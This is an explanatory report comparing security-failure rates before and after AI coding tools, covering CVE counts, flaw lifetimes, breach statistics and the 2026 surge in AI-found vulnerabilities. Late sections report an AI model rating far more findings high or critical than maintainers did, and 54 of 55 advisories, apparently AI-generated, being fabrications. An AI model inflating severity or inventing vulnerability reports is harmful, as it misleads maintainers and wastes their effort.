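# Security failures from AI-written and rapidly released code, measured against the rate before AI

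## How a flaw in code becomes a security failure

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to do something the owner did not allow, such as reading other people's records or taking over a machine. People have always written code with vulnerabilities. Since 2021, language models, the AI behind chatbots, have written a growing share of the world's code, and many organisations now ship changes faster than they did when people typed every line. Determining whether this has made security failures more common requires the base rate, which is how often they occurred, per stated unit, before AI coding tools came into wide use in about 2022.

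The failure rate can rise or fall over the same period depending on whether it is measured per thousand lines of code, per release, or per company per year. Much of the disagreement about AI and software security comes from people comparing rates measured in different units.

### How AI came to write code

AI-written code is code that a language model produced, whether or not a person edited it afterwards. Completion tools reached programmers first. In June 2021 GitHub (2021), a company that hosts code for other developers, opened a technical preview of Copilot, which suggests whole lines or functions as the programmer types. GitHub (2022) put it on sale to all developers a year later. That is one reason to draw the line between "before" and "after" AI around 2022. With completion tools, the programmer still accepts or discards each suggestion.

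A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. In the version GitHub (2025) released in preview in May 2025, a developer assigns the agent an issue, which is a written description of a bug or a wanted feature. The agent explores the project's code, makes its changes in a separate cloud workspace, runs the project's tests and then tags the developer for review. GitHub recommended it at the time for tasks of low to medium complexity in well-tested projects. By September, every paying subscriber had access, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent is now generally available* (2025).

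Vibe coding means building software by instructing an AI and accepting its code without reading it closely, and people can do it with almost any of these tools. The programmer Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025, writing "I don't read the diffs anymore" (a diff is the list of lines that a change adds or removes) and recommending the method for throwaway weekend projects. *Vibe Coding* (2026) distinguishes it from agentic programming, in which people have models write all of their code but still review it and care about its structure, though it notes that many people now use "vibe coding" for both. This makes security harder to study, because a story about a "vibe-coded" application may not make clear whether anyone read the code.

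### One missing check, from keyboard to theft

A web application that books clinic appointments, for example, might keep patients' details in a database that returns any record to anyone who requests it, because nobody wrote the rule limiting each patient to their own. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the standard catalogue of coding weaknesses (each category is a CWE class), calls this flaw missing authorisation. MITRE's *CWE-862* defines it as software performing no authorisation check when someone tries to reach a resource or perform an action. The flaw is a fair example because it is both old and current. MITRE links it to lists of serious weaknesses from 2010 and 2011, long before AI coding tools. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* reports that the wider category, broken access control, ranks first among web risks in the 2025 list from the security non-profit OWASP.

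The flaw begins when a programmer leaves out a permission check. In one of MITRE's examples, a function looks up employees by name. It guards against SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through an input field, but never checks whether the person asking is allowed to see employee data. In another, a message board confirms that the user has logged in, then displays any message whose number the user enters, including other people's private messages. Both programs work correctly for honest users. MITRE says developers make this mistake when they adapt a single-user program for many users, or assume that attackers cannot alter the data a browser sends with each request.

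In the clinic's case, the omission may be in the database's settings rather than the application's own code. Supabase, a company that hosts databases for web applications, gives each project a Data API, an address through which a browser can query the database directly. Access is controlled by grants, which determine which classes of user can reach a table, and by row-level security, which determines which rows they see. Supabase's *Row Level Security* describes the latter as authorisation rules that run inside the database. According to Supabase's *Securing your API*, row-level security is on by default for tables created through the company's dashboard, but somebody has to switch it on for tables created with the SQL editor or any other tool. That includes tables created by a script, whether a language model or a person wrote it. On projects that still have the older default grants, anyone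 who knows the project's address can read, change or delete the data in a new table without row-level security. (Supabase is changing the default so that developers must choose to expose a table.) Switching the protection on takes one line of code, but the application's anonymous visitors then see no data until someone writes the access rules, which gives a hurried developer a reason to leave it off.

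Next, review and testing miss the flaw. In code review, someone or something other than the author examines a change before it is merged, or added to the shared code. By Google's account of its own process, reviewers comment on the change, the author revises it, and another engineer must mark it "looks good to me". An owner of that part of the code and someone with proven command of the programming language's conventions must also approve it, though one person often fills all three roles. Google says code review is far from universal in the industry. Even a careful reviewer has difficulty noticing a forgotten check, because a diff shows the lines that changed and the missing check isn't among them.

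Static analysis, which automatically checks source code for suspicious patterns without running it, has a similar limitation. OWASP's *Source Code Analysis Tools* says such tools can find SQL injection and memory errors on a large scale but struggle to find access control problems. They also tend to miss configuration faults, which often do not appear in the code. MITRE adds that some functions are meant to be public, so a tool that flags every absent check raises false alarms. It rates the effectiveness of automatic static analysis at finding missing authorisation as "limited", and that of manual analysis as "moderate". Any study that counts flaws by running static analysis will therefore undercount missing authorisation, in human and AI-written code alike. Narrower checks can do better. Supabase's *RLS Disabled in Public*, for example, reports an error for every public table without row-level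 security, though somebody still has to run it and act on the result.

Then the team releases the application. Rapid release means shipping changes anywhere from every few weeks to many times a day. This leaves less time to notice the open table before launch, but it also gets repairs to users sooner. The usual measure of failed releases is the change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a fault needing a fix or a rollback to the previous version. An open table can go uncounted for months because nothing visibly breaks.

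Releasing an application does little harm if it runs only on one laptop or inside a company's private network. The flaw is exposed to attack once the database accepts requests from the internet and holds real patients' details. Someone then has to find it, whether the developer, a researcher who reports it, or a thief. If the thief finds it first, or the repair comes late, the thief exploits it and copies the records.

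### What each count leaves out

Every stage has its own statistic.

| Stage | What happens to the missing check | What people count |
|---|---|---|
| Written | A person or a model creates the table without access rules | Flaws per line of code, or per programming task |
| Missed | Reviewers, tests and scanners let it through | Flaws merged, per change or per project |
| Released | The application goes live | Change failure rate |
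| Exposed | The database answers the whole internet | Reachable systems with the flaw |
| Found | A researcher, the owner or a thief notices | CVE records per year |
| Exploited | The thief takes the records | Exploited vulnerabilities, incidents, breaches |

A CVE record is a public, numbered entry for one disclosed vulnerability. Software makers, researchers and other bodies authorised by the CVE Program assign the numbers under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The rules call for a number where there is reasonable evidence of a vulnerability and someone has disclosed it or will. They recommend disclosure where the harm could be significant, but the programme imposes no disclosure policy, so a clinic that repairs its booking site without disclosing the flaw adds nothing to the count. An internal tool that was never publicly available should get no number either.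 Services that exist only on the supplier's own servers can have one, under a special tag. A single flaw in a component that a thousand products share gets one number. Better searching can also raise the number of known vulnerabilities when code has not got worse. Because of this detection effect, a jump in the yearly number of CVE records is not enough by itself to judge the quality of new code.

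The best-known count of exploited vulnerabilities, those that attackers have used against real targets, comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires each entry in its catalogue to have a CVE number, reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear remedy. Failed attempts count as exploitation, even against a honeypot, which is a decoy system that defenders set up to attract attackers. Scanning for the flaw and publishing code that demonstrates an attack do not count. The catalogue can therefore include a vulnerability that has hurt nobody, but it leaves out the clinic's open database, regardless of what the thief took, because the database has no CVE number.

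An incident is an event in which a system's security or availability failed in practice, and a breach is an incident that exposed data to someone not entitled to it. Those who keep statistics define a breach more narrowly. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the US telecoms company, counts only the confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party, "not just potential exposure". If a researcher finds the clinic's table open and nobody else accessed it, Verizon would not count a breach, though a newspaper may well call it one. Breach totals also include break-ins through stolen passwords and deceptive emails, so they can rise in a year when software did not get worse.

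Some invented arithmetic shows how loosely the early stages connect. The number of flaws that a team merges is roughly

lines written × flaws per line × the share of flaws that review and testing miss.

Suppose a team writes 200,000 lines of code a year with one security flaw per 2,000 lines, and its checks catch 80% of the flaws. It writes 100 flaws and merges 20. It adopts an AI tool that produces a quarter fewer flaws per line, and its output doubles. Now it writes 150 flaws and, if its checks still catch 80%, merges 30. If the reviewers, with twice as much to read, catch only 70%, it merges 45. That is more than twice as many as before, even though the code as written has fewer flaws per line. If the team instead spent some of the time it saved on better checks and caught 90%, it would merge 15, fewer than before it adopted the tool. These figures don't determine how many flaws are exposed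 to the internet, or how many an attacker finds before the owner does.

### Three claims inside one question

People who say that AI-written code is making software less secure may mean any of the following:

1. AI-written code contains more vulnerabilities per unit than code that people write for the same purpose.
2. Teams that use AI ship more code and check each change less.
3. More real harm results, in the form of exploited vulnerabilities, incidents and breaches.

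Researchers can test the claim about flaws per unit by giving people and models the same tasks, or by comparing finished code from real projects. The result can depend on the unit. If a model writes twice as many lines as a person to build the same feature and makes the same number of mistakes, its code has half as many flaws per line but the same number per feature. Researchers can test the claim about volume and checking without judging the quality of AI-written code, by using records of how much code teams merge, how often they release, and how much attention each change gets before it is merged.

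Harm is the hardest of the three to test, because it needs a base rate for the same kind of harm and a way to show that AI wrote the code that failed. It does not follow from the other two, since extra flaws may sit in applications that hold nothing worth stealing or in places where a later check stops them. Harm could also rise without any new code. Attackers increasingly use generative AI to research vulnerabilities, according to Verizon, and the flaws they find can be ones that people wrote years ago.

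## How often software failed before AI wrote code

A base rate needs a count, a denominator, and a time period. The years from 2015 to 2021 are suitable because people wrote nearly all the code released before Copilot went on sale. However, many flaws found in 2015 were already years old, and many that programmers introduced in 2021 were found only later, in counts that also include AI-written code.

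### CVE records per year

CVE records are the easiest thing to count. The CVE Program (2022) gives these totals:

| 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,494 | 6,457 | 14,645 | 16,512 | 17,308 | 18,375 | 20,161 |

The yearly count tripled in six years, and more than half of the rise came between 2016 and 2017. According to Rapid7 (2018), a security company, researchers had been finding more flaws for years, but the totals stayed flat before 2017 because the CVE Program could process only so many. The jump therefore does not mean that software became twice as bad in a year. At the start of 2016, only 24 organisations could assign CVE numbers, and MITRE produced all the records itself (CVE Program, 2023). TechBeacon's *The state of vulnerability reports* gives the programme's budget as $6.7 million in 2012 and $1.7 million in 2015. The programme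 then let more outsiders assign numbers. Rapid7 says that in December 2016 it became one of the first third parties with authority to number flaws in other companies' products. Until then, most assigners had numbered only flaws in their own. By January 2021, 152 organisations in 25 countries could assign numbers (CVE Program, 2021).

The measured growth rate therefore depends heavily on the starting year. CVE records grew by about 21% a year from 2015 to 2021, but by about 8% a year if the count starts in 2017, after the rule change. Gamblin (2024), a researcher who publishes yearly tallies, counted 25,081 records for 2022, about 24% more than in 2021. That increase is close to the average rate since 2015 but about three times the rate since 2017. AI-written code can explain little of it, since Copilot had been on general sale for only half of 2022 and flaws usually take much longer than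 that to surface.

The way organisations assign vulnerability numbers kept changing. Gamblin found that nearly a quarter of the 2023 records came from four organisations that mostly catalogue flaws in open-source projects and in add-ons for the website software WordPress. He removed 2,112 rejected records because some organisations publish their unused numbers and immediately reject them, which inflates a raw count.

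The records also miss many vulnerabilities. Flashpoint, a company that sells its own vulnerability database, counted 28,695 disclosures in 2021, about 40% more than the CVE total. It has a commercial interest in the gap, but academic researchers have also found unrecorded vulnerabilities. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues collected 263 vulnerabilities fixed in the OpenBSD operating system between 1998 and 2020, and 136 of them had no CVE number. For the Firefox browser, they found 175 CVE numbers that each covered two or more separate flaws.

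Even a perfect count of flaws would not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many lines of code the world runs, and the amount grew throughout the period. Mertens (2017), in *2017, The Flood of CVEs*, noted that carmakers and a maker of home appliances had begun to appear in the CVE records, and that companies had started paying outsiders to report flaws. He argued that a product with ten CVE records may be safer than one with two if more people are examining it and its maker repairs what they find.

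Some researchers count vulnerabilities per software package instead. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) gives an average of 1.75 per package for npm, the main registry of JavaScript components. That average covers only packages with at least one known vulnerability, so it measures how vulnerabilities cluster in affected packages and doesn't show what share of all npm packages are affected.

### The share that attackers used

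Most disclosed flaws never hurt anyone, so the share that attackers exploit is a better guide to harm than the total. That share is harder to establish for the years before AI wrote code. CISA opened its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities only in November 2021, so official data barely cover those years, and the available estimates come from companies.

Kenna Security's *By the Numbers* (2023) estimates that just over 4% of published vulnerabilities pose a real risk, which would be about 800 of those published in 2021. Kenna, which sells tools for deciding what to repair first, was judging risk rather than counting observed attacks. In *AI Hype vs. Reality*, Recorded Future identified 446 vulnerabilities under active attack in 2025, about 0.9% of the nearly 50,000 disclosed that year.

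The difference between 4% and 0.9% does not show that exploitation has become rarer, because Kenna's figure covers all the flaws it judged dangerous, while Recorded Future's covers attacks that one company noticed in one year. The 446 can also include flaws disclosed long before 2025, so dividing them by that year's disclosures mixes two groups. A sound comparison would follow all the flaws disclosed in a given year for a fixed time and count the ones attackers had used by the end.

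### Flaws per million lines

The natural way to compare human and AI-written code is by failures per line of code. Measuring that rate well takes years of records from a single project, so the best-known figures come partly from before 2015.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter studied fifteen releases of OpenBSD between 1998 and 2005. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long made security a priority. They compiled 140 vulnerabilities from the project's security page and four public databases, and traced each one by hand to the release that first contained it. They then divided the number of vulnerabilities introduced in each release by the number of lines that release had added or altered.

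The average was 6.57 reported vulnerabilities per million lines of code, and individual releases ranged from none to 33. The release with the highest rate had introduced new encryption and key-exchange software, and Ozment and Schechter suspected that such code draws more attention from people hunting for flaws. They also looked for a link between the size of a release and the number of flaws that surfaced within four years. With only eight releases old enough to test, they found no statistically significant correlation, so the study does not establish that twice as much code brings twice as many vulnerabilities.

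Ozment and Schechter cite an estimate of 3 to 6 defects of all kinds per thousand lines of well-written code. That is several hundred times their own figure of 6.6 reported vulnerabilities per million lines, because most bugs are not vulnerabilities and many vulnerabilities stay unreported. A ratio between the 6.6 figure and a count from static analysis of fresh code would not be meaningful either, because the 6.6 figure covers only flaws that people reported in released software.

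Shi and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added Firefox from 2011. One of their measures, residual density, is the number of flaws present on a given date but discovered only later, divided by the total lines of code on that date. It averaged 3.86 per million lines for OpenBSD and 45.94 for Firefox. This twelvefold difference doesn't reflect programmers' carelessness alone, because more people use Firefox, its makers pay for reports of flaws, and a browser handles whatever a hostile website sends it. Since two human-written codebases can differ by more than a factor of ten, differences between projects could easily hide a gap of 20% or 50% between human and AI-written code.

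If human-written code was already getting safer before AI, a flat failure rate in the AI era would look worse. Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery in any given program over long periods, which would mean that years of finding and fixing flaws had barely reduced the supply. Ozment and Schechter disagreed, at least for OpenBSD. Reports of flaws dating from the first release they studied fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

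Shi and colleagues found that overall vulnerability density kept falling in both OpenBSD and Firefox, but the density in newly added code fluctuated with no clear improvement. Old code became safer because people repaired it, while new code stayed about as risky as before. AI-written code is nearly always new, so it should be compared with new human code. Comparing it with a codebase that people have been repairing for twenty years would make AI look worse than it is.

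### How long flaws stayed hidden

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured the time between the change that introduced a vulnerability and the change that fixed it. They studied eleven large open-source projects written mainly in C and C++, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. For each fix, they used the project's history to find when someone had last changed the affected lines. This often gave several dates, so they took an average, giving more weight to the changes that came up most often.

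They checked the method against 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins researchers and developers had already identified. The method overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. Its estimates for single vulnerabilities were often wrong by years, so they reported averages only for groups of at least twenty.

Across 5,436 vulnerabilities the mean lifetime was 1,501 days, a little over four years, and the median was 1,078 days. The mean ran from 758 days in Chromium, the code on which Google builds its Chrome browser, to 3,169 days in the network tool tcpdump. The lifetimes followed an exponential curve closely, much like radioactive decay. On that curve the share of eventually discovered flaws that people have fixed within *t* days of writing them is

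1 − e^(−*t*/1501).

On this curve, about 22% of flaws are fixed within one year, 52% within three and 70% within five. If the curve applied to AI-written code, a flaw written by a coding agent in December 2025 would have roughly a one-in-five chance of being fixed by December 2026. Better searching would shorten the delay, but a low count of flaws traced to AI so far is still weak evidence that the code is sound. The delay also means that about half of the flaws these projects fixed in mid-2024 would date from before mid-2021, when almost no AI-written code existed.

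Other studies give shorter or longer lifetimes, mainly because they date the introduction of a flaw differently. The median lifetime of a Firefox flaw is 1,082 days according to Alexopoulos and colleagues and 308 days according to Shi and colleagues. Shi and colleagues counted from the most recent change to any of the repaired lines and ignored any time before the release of Firefox 4.0 in March 2011. For Android, *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) gives a mean of 883 or 1,350 days for the same 549 flaws, depending on whether it counts from the newest or the oldest relevant change. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) reports about four years before detection, and adds that its method probably overestimates the time.

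Vulnerability lifetimes were also growing, by about 43 days a year across the eleven projects. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that developers were introducing significantly fewer vulnerabilities over time. They thought it less likely that lifetimes were growing because developers were adding few new flaws and working through a backlog of old ones, since that would have changed the shape of the curve of lifetimes, which had only stretched.

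*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of encryption libraries, distinguishes how long a flaw stays in the code from how long attackers can exploit it. Attackers can exploit a flaw from the first affected release until the user installs the fix, which can be long after the developers publish it.

### Heartbleed, Equifax and Log4Shell

Three well-known failures show how these delays played out in code that people wrote.

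Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, which a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt traffic. One computer could check that its connection to another was alive by sending a short message and asking for it back. The request stated the message's length, but OpenSSL didn't check that the length was correct. An attacker could send a tiny message, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. A volunteer's contribution introduced the flaw at the end of 2011, a reviewer let it through, and researchers disclosed it in April 2014. It lasted a little over two years, whereas Alexopoulos and colleagues found that OpenSSL flaws lasted seven years on average.

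People looked harder for vulnerabilities after the alarm. By the end of 2016, OpenSSL's developers were committing three times as many changes per month as before and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The project was healthier, although anyone reading only the CVE totals would have concluded that it had suddenly become much worse.

In 2017, attackers breached Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, through a flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used framework for building web applications. A fix was already available. According to a 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office, the US government's computer emergency team had warned of the flaw in March 2017. Equifax forwarded the warning to its system administrators, but the mailing list was out of date and the people responsible for the affected system never received it. A scan about a week later also missed the flaw on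 the website where consumers disputed their credit records. The attackers entered through that site in May and went unnoticed for about 76 days, partly because an expired certificate had stopped a device from inspecting encrypted traffic. They took personal data on at least 145.5 million people. Human programmers wrote the flaw, but the breach followed from failures in communication, scanning and monitoring that a record of code quality would not show.

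Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a component that Java programs use to log events. Log4j treated certain text in a log entry as an instruction to fetch something from another address. An attacker who could get such text logged, for instance by typing it into a username field, could make the server download and run the attacker's program. Developers had added the feature in 2013, so the flaw was in publicly available code for about eight years. Flashpoint's review of 2021 treats it as the year's most significant vulnerability. Many other products included Log4j, often inside other components, so many organisations had to find out whether they were running it before they could fix it.

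In the yearly CVE totals, a year with one Log4Shell and 20,000 trivial flaws looks the same as a year with 20,001 trivial flaws.

### How breaches began

Breach statistics come closer to measuring damage, and Verizon publishes the longest-running series. Verizon (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, the first time in 19 years that this route overtook stolen credentials such as passwords. The share was 20% a year earlier (Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*). The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Stolen credentials therefore outranked exploited vulnerabilities in every edition that covers 2015 to 2021. For the year to October 2023, Security Management's *Verizon DBIR* (2024) reports that nearly 38% of 10,626 breaches used compromised credentials, more than twice the share for phishing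 or for exploited vulnerabilities.

The result again depends on what is counted. Passwork, which sells password software, points out that stolen credentials were the first step in only 13% of the breaches in the 2026 edition but appeared at some point in 39%. Comparing the 2024 edition's 38% with the 13% makes password theft appear to have fallen sharply, while comparing it with the 39% suggests almost no change. Misconfiguration, as in the clinic's open database, is hard to place in such a ranking, and Verizon classes that kind of breach as an error.

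The share of breaches that begin with exploited vulnerabilities can also rise when software hasn't changed. Suppose 200 of 1,000 breaches begin this way, and better login security then prevents 355 of the other 800. The exploited share rises from 20% to 31%, although the number of such breaches is still 200. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the recent rise more to slow patching than to attackers' use of AI, and that the average time to patch had grown by almost two weeks. Slow patching, which was also the problem at Equifax, can worsen while the quality of new code stays the same.

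### Rates to compare against

The figures below describe software that people wrote, except for the most recent breach shares. Each figure should be compared only with later figures that use the same unit and denominator.

| Rate | Figure | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE records per year | 14,645 in 2017, rising about 8% a year to 20,161 in 2021 | CVE Program | Depends on who may assign numbers; no denominator |
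| Published flaws that pose a real risk | Just over 4% | Kenna Security | A vendor's judgement of danger, not observed attacks |
| Reported flaws per million new or changed lines | 6.6 on average, from 0 to 33 by release (OpenBSD, 1998–2005) | Ozment and Schechter | One unusually careful project |
| Flaws present but not yet known, per million lines | 3.9 (OpenBSD, 1998–2020); 45.9 (Firefox, 2011–2020) | Shi and colleagues | Rises with the effort spent searching |
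| Time from introduction to fix | Mean 1,501 days, median 1,078 | Alexopoulos and colleagues | Large C and C++ projects; discovered flaws only |
| Breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability | Below stolen credentials until the 2026 edition; 20%, then 31%, in the last two | Verizon; Infosecurity Magazine | Moves when other causes rise or fall |

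## Why vulnerability counts doubled in 2026

The number of CVE records grew by about 8% a year between 2017 and 2021, then more than doubled in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck's count for the year reached 100,222 on 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

The existing trend does not explain the doubling. In February, FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, forecast close to 60,000 vulnerabilities for 2026. It also gave a 10% chance of more than 118,000, according to Computer Weekly. By mid-year the forecast had risen only to about 66,000, according to Trend Micro (2026).

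AI-written code spread over the same period, so the surge could have happened because AI writes worse code. If the detection effect caused it instead, many of the extra records should describe old code, and the number of flaws that attackers use should have grown more slowly than the number disclosed.

### Exploited flaws grew more slowly

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026, and Markovic (2026) gives its main figures in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. Monthly CVE records rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google's analysts saw attackers exploit 0.23% of the year's disclosures. They counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in those eight months, against 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by two-thirds, from about 10.6 to about 17.6.

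Exploitation therefore came fairly close to keeping pace with disclosure. An exploited share of one in 431 implies about 60,800 disclosures over the eight months, or 7,600 a month, compared with about 4,000 a month in 2025 based on CVE.ICU's total. On that rough comparison, which mixes two organisations' counts, disclosures rose by about 90% while the exploited share fell only from 0.26% to 0.23%. Google's data do not fit the explanation that the only change was searchers finding thousands of harmless flaws.

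Google's analysts, however, think most of the extra attacks came from n-days, which are flaws that the software's maker has already disclosed and patched, and they do not blame worse code. Zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists, went from about 8 a month to 11. Subtracting them from the monthly totals leaves roughly 3 n-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026. The analysts suggest that attackers may be using language models to study patches and work out how to attack unpatched systems. If so, better searching for flaws could also raise the exploited count, because more disclosures mean more patches to study. After an AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more within seven.

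VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that exploitation grew more slowly than disclosure. Published records were 45% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while newly confirmed exploited vulnerabilities rose 10%, to 495. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, in line with 2024 and 2025, although far more flaws were published. VulnCheck also tracked 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% for all flaws. With only 14 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%, and VulnCheck notes that exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure.

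KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) found 324 additions to CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2026 up to 27 November, compared with 224 in all of 2025.

| Who counted exploited vulnerabilities | Earlier period | 2026 | Change in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 127 in 2025 (10.6 a month) | 141 in eight months (17.6 a month) | +67% |
| CISA, tallied by KBY Technologies | 224 in 2025 (18.7 a month) | 324 to 27 November (29.8 a month) | +60% |
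| VulnCheck | About 450 in the second half of 2025 (75 a month) | 495 in the first half (82.5 a month) | +10% |

VulnCheck reports a smaller rise partly because its figures stop at the end of June, before the largest monthly batches of disclosures, and because it compares consecutive half-years.

### Why Google and VulnCheck report different shares

VulnCheck's exploited share of 1.4% is six times Google's 0.23%, mostly because the two organisations count different things.

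VulnCheck divides the number of flaws that first showed evidence of exploitation in the half-year by the number of records published in that period. The exploited flaws can be of any age, and 148 of the 495 had been published more than a year earlier. Google's share covers only flaws disclosed in 2026, which attackers have had less time to exploit.

VulnCheck also gathers evidence from more sources. It credits 79 sources with being first to report an attack, including Patchstack and Wordfence, which specialise in WordPress add-ons, and a third of its 2026 entries concern software for managing websites. It also runs its own decoys, and only 12 of the 61 flaws it saw attackers use against them were in CISA's catalogue. Google Threat Intelligence Group says its review of zero-days in 2025 combines its own research with reliable public reporting, and warns that this may not capture all exploitation.

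The gap between VulnCheck's and Google's counts probably comes more from the breadth of evidence each uses than from the age of the flaws. Even among flaws published in 2025, CyberScoop reports, VulnCheck found 422 that were exploited, more than three times Google's 127 for that year. Comparing Google's 0.23% for 2026 with VulnCheck's figure for an earlier year would therefore show a large but meaningless fall.

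### AI tools searching old code

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model so they could look for vulnerabilities in their own and other widely used software. According to a summary on daily.dev, Mozilla used the model to find 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, ten times as many as with an earlier Claude model.

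The effect soon reached the CVE totals. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) compared the number of CVE records from each supplier in roughly the first four months of 2026 with the same period in 2025. Mozilla's count rose 157% and Chrome's rose 563%. GitHub, which assigns CVE numbers for many open-source projects, issued 476% more. No reporter accounted for more than about 3% of GitHub's volume and no project for more than about 7%, so GitHub's increase did not come from a single reporter or project. Mozilla described the flaws it was fixing as "latent security vulnerabilities". Garrity suspects that AI was behind the Chrome increase, but Google had not confirmed which tools were involved.

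Microsoft's monthly releases grew even faster. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) counts 975 vulnerability advisories in September and 1,415 in October, against about 100 a month before June. Attackers had exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October ones, according to Hinton (2026) in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. (Talos is the security research unit of the network company Cisco, and Dontje writes for it.) Customers still have to install all those fixes, and Hendrix and Faler (2026) note in *Bugmageddon?* that the rush to install them may have contributed to outages in November.

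The speed of the jump is good evidence against worse code as the main cause, because flaws usually take years to surface. Suppose developers had suddenly begun adding twice as many flaws on 1 January 2026, while everyone searched exactly as hard as before. On the curve that Alexopoulos and colleagues fitted, with a mean lifetime of 1,501 days, the extra disclosures by the end of August would be

1 − e^(−243/1501) ≈ 15%

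of the old monthly total. The actual rise from January to August was 113%. To produce that without better searching, developers would have had to add more than eight times as many flaws as before. The curve comes from large C and C++ projects, and flaws in small web applications may surface sooner, but they would have to surface very much sooner to close the gap.

Some of the flaws are too old for AI to have written. Among the early Mythos finds, daily.dev lists a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a program that converts audio and video. The OpenBSD flaw dates from about 1999, near the start of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, but their tally of 140 OpenBSD vulnerabilities could not include it because nobody had found it yet. Their rate of 6.57 per million lines was therefore too low, as were other base rates from before 2026, by an amount that is only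 now becoming clear. Comparing those rates with the rate for AI-written code that a 2026 model has searched is therefore biased against AI-written code.

Nobody knows how much of the surge came from people using AI to search for flaws. According to Cornelißen, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of it to AI, yet by 9 November VulnCheck could credit only 442 records to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Bressers could still be right, since many other people search with AI tools, but his estimate rests on judgement. CVE records have no standard field for AI discovery, and Markovic adds that cloud providers often fix AI-found flaws without requesting a CVE number. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also lists causes that have little to do with AI, such as organisations that assign CVE numbers clearing their backlogs, more projects publishing advisories through GitHub,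 and growth in the amount of software.

Much of what Glasswing has found is not yet in the CVE count. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Software maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the flaws. More than 31,000 candidates were still waiting for review. If half of those became CVE records in 2027, they would add nearly 16,000 to that year's total, regardless of the quality of code written that year.

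The candidates deserve some caution. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers assessed. Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five "confirmed" vulnerabilities and accepted one. That result is compatible with the outside firms' 94% confirmation rate, because a reviewer can confirm that a bug exists while a maintainer decides that it poses no security risk. Curl is also unusually well tested, and five reports are a very small sample.

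Talos's researchers expect the surge to pass. They say the models find known types of flaw more efficiently but have not found a new class. Hinton reports that they compare the surge to the one in format string flaws, which researchers first recognised in 2000. Discoveries of those flaws climbed until 2005, then fell as the stock of old mistakes ran down. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, saw signs in early November that the surge had peaked, according to Hendrix and Faler. A fall in the yearly count after the backlog clears would support the view that better detection contributed to the surge. If the count stays high for years while searching stays constant, worse or more plentiful new code becomes a more likely explanation.

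### Records of flaws that do not exist

AI-invented vulnerabilities also add to the count. In July 2026 a new GitHub account published 55 advisories, many of them about SQLite, a small database engine used in many applications. In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, Berger (2026) describes how researchers at the software company JFrog compared the SQLite claims with the official source code, compiled the releases in question, and ran the supplied attacks under a tool that detects memory errors. None of the attacks worked. One advisory cited lines 3,555 and 3,575 of a file that was 2,706 lines long. Another located a flaw in a function that did not yet exist in the version it listed as affected. The researchers judged 54 of the 55 advisories to be complete fabrications, and the other described a real bug with unverified details.

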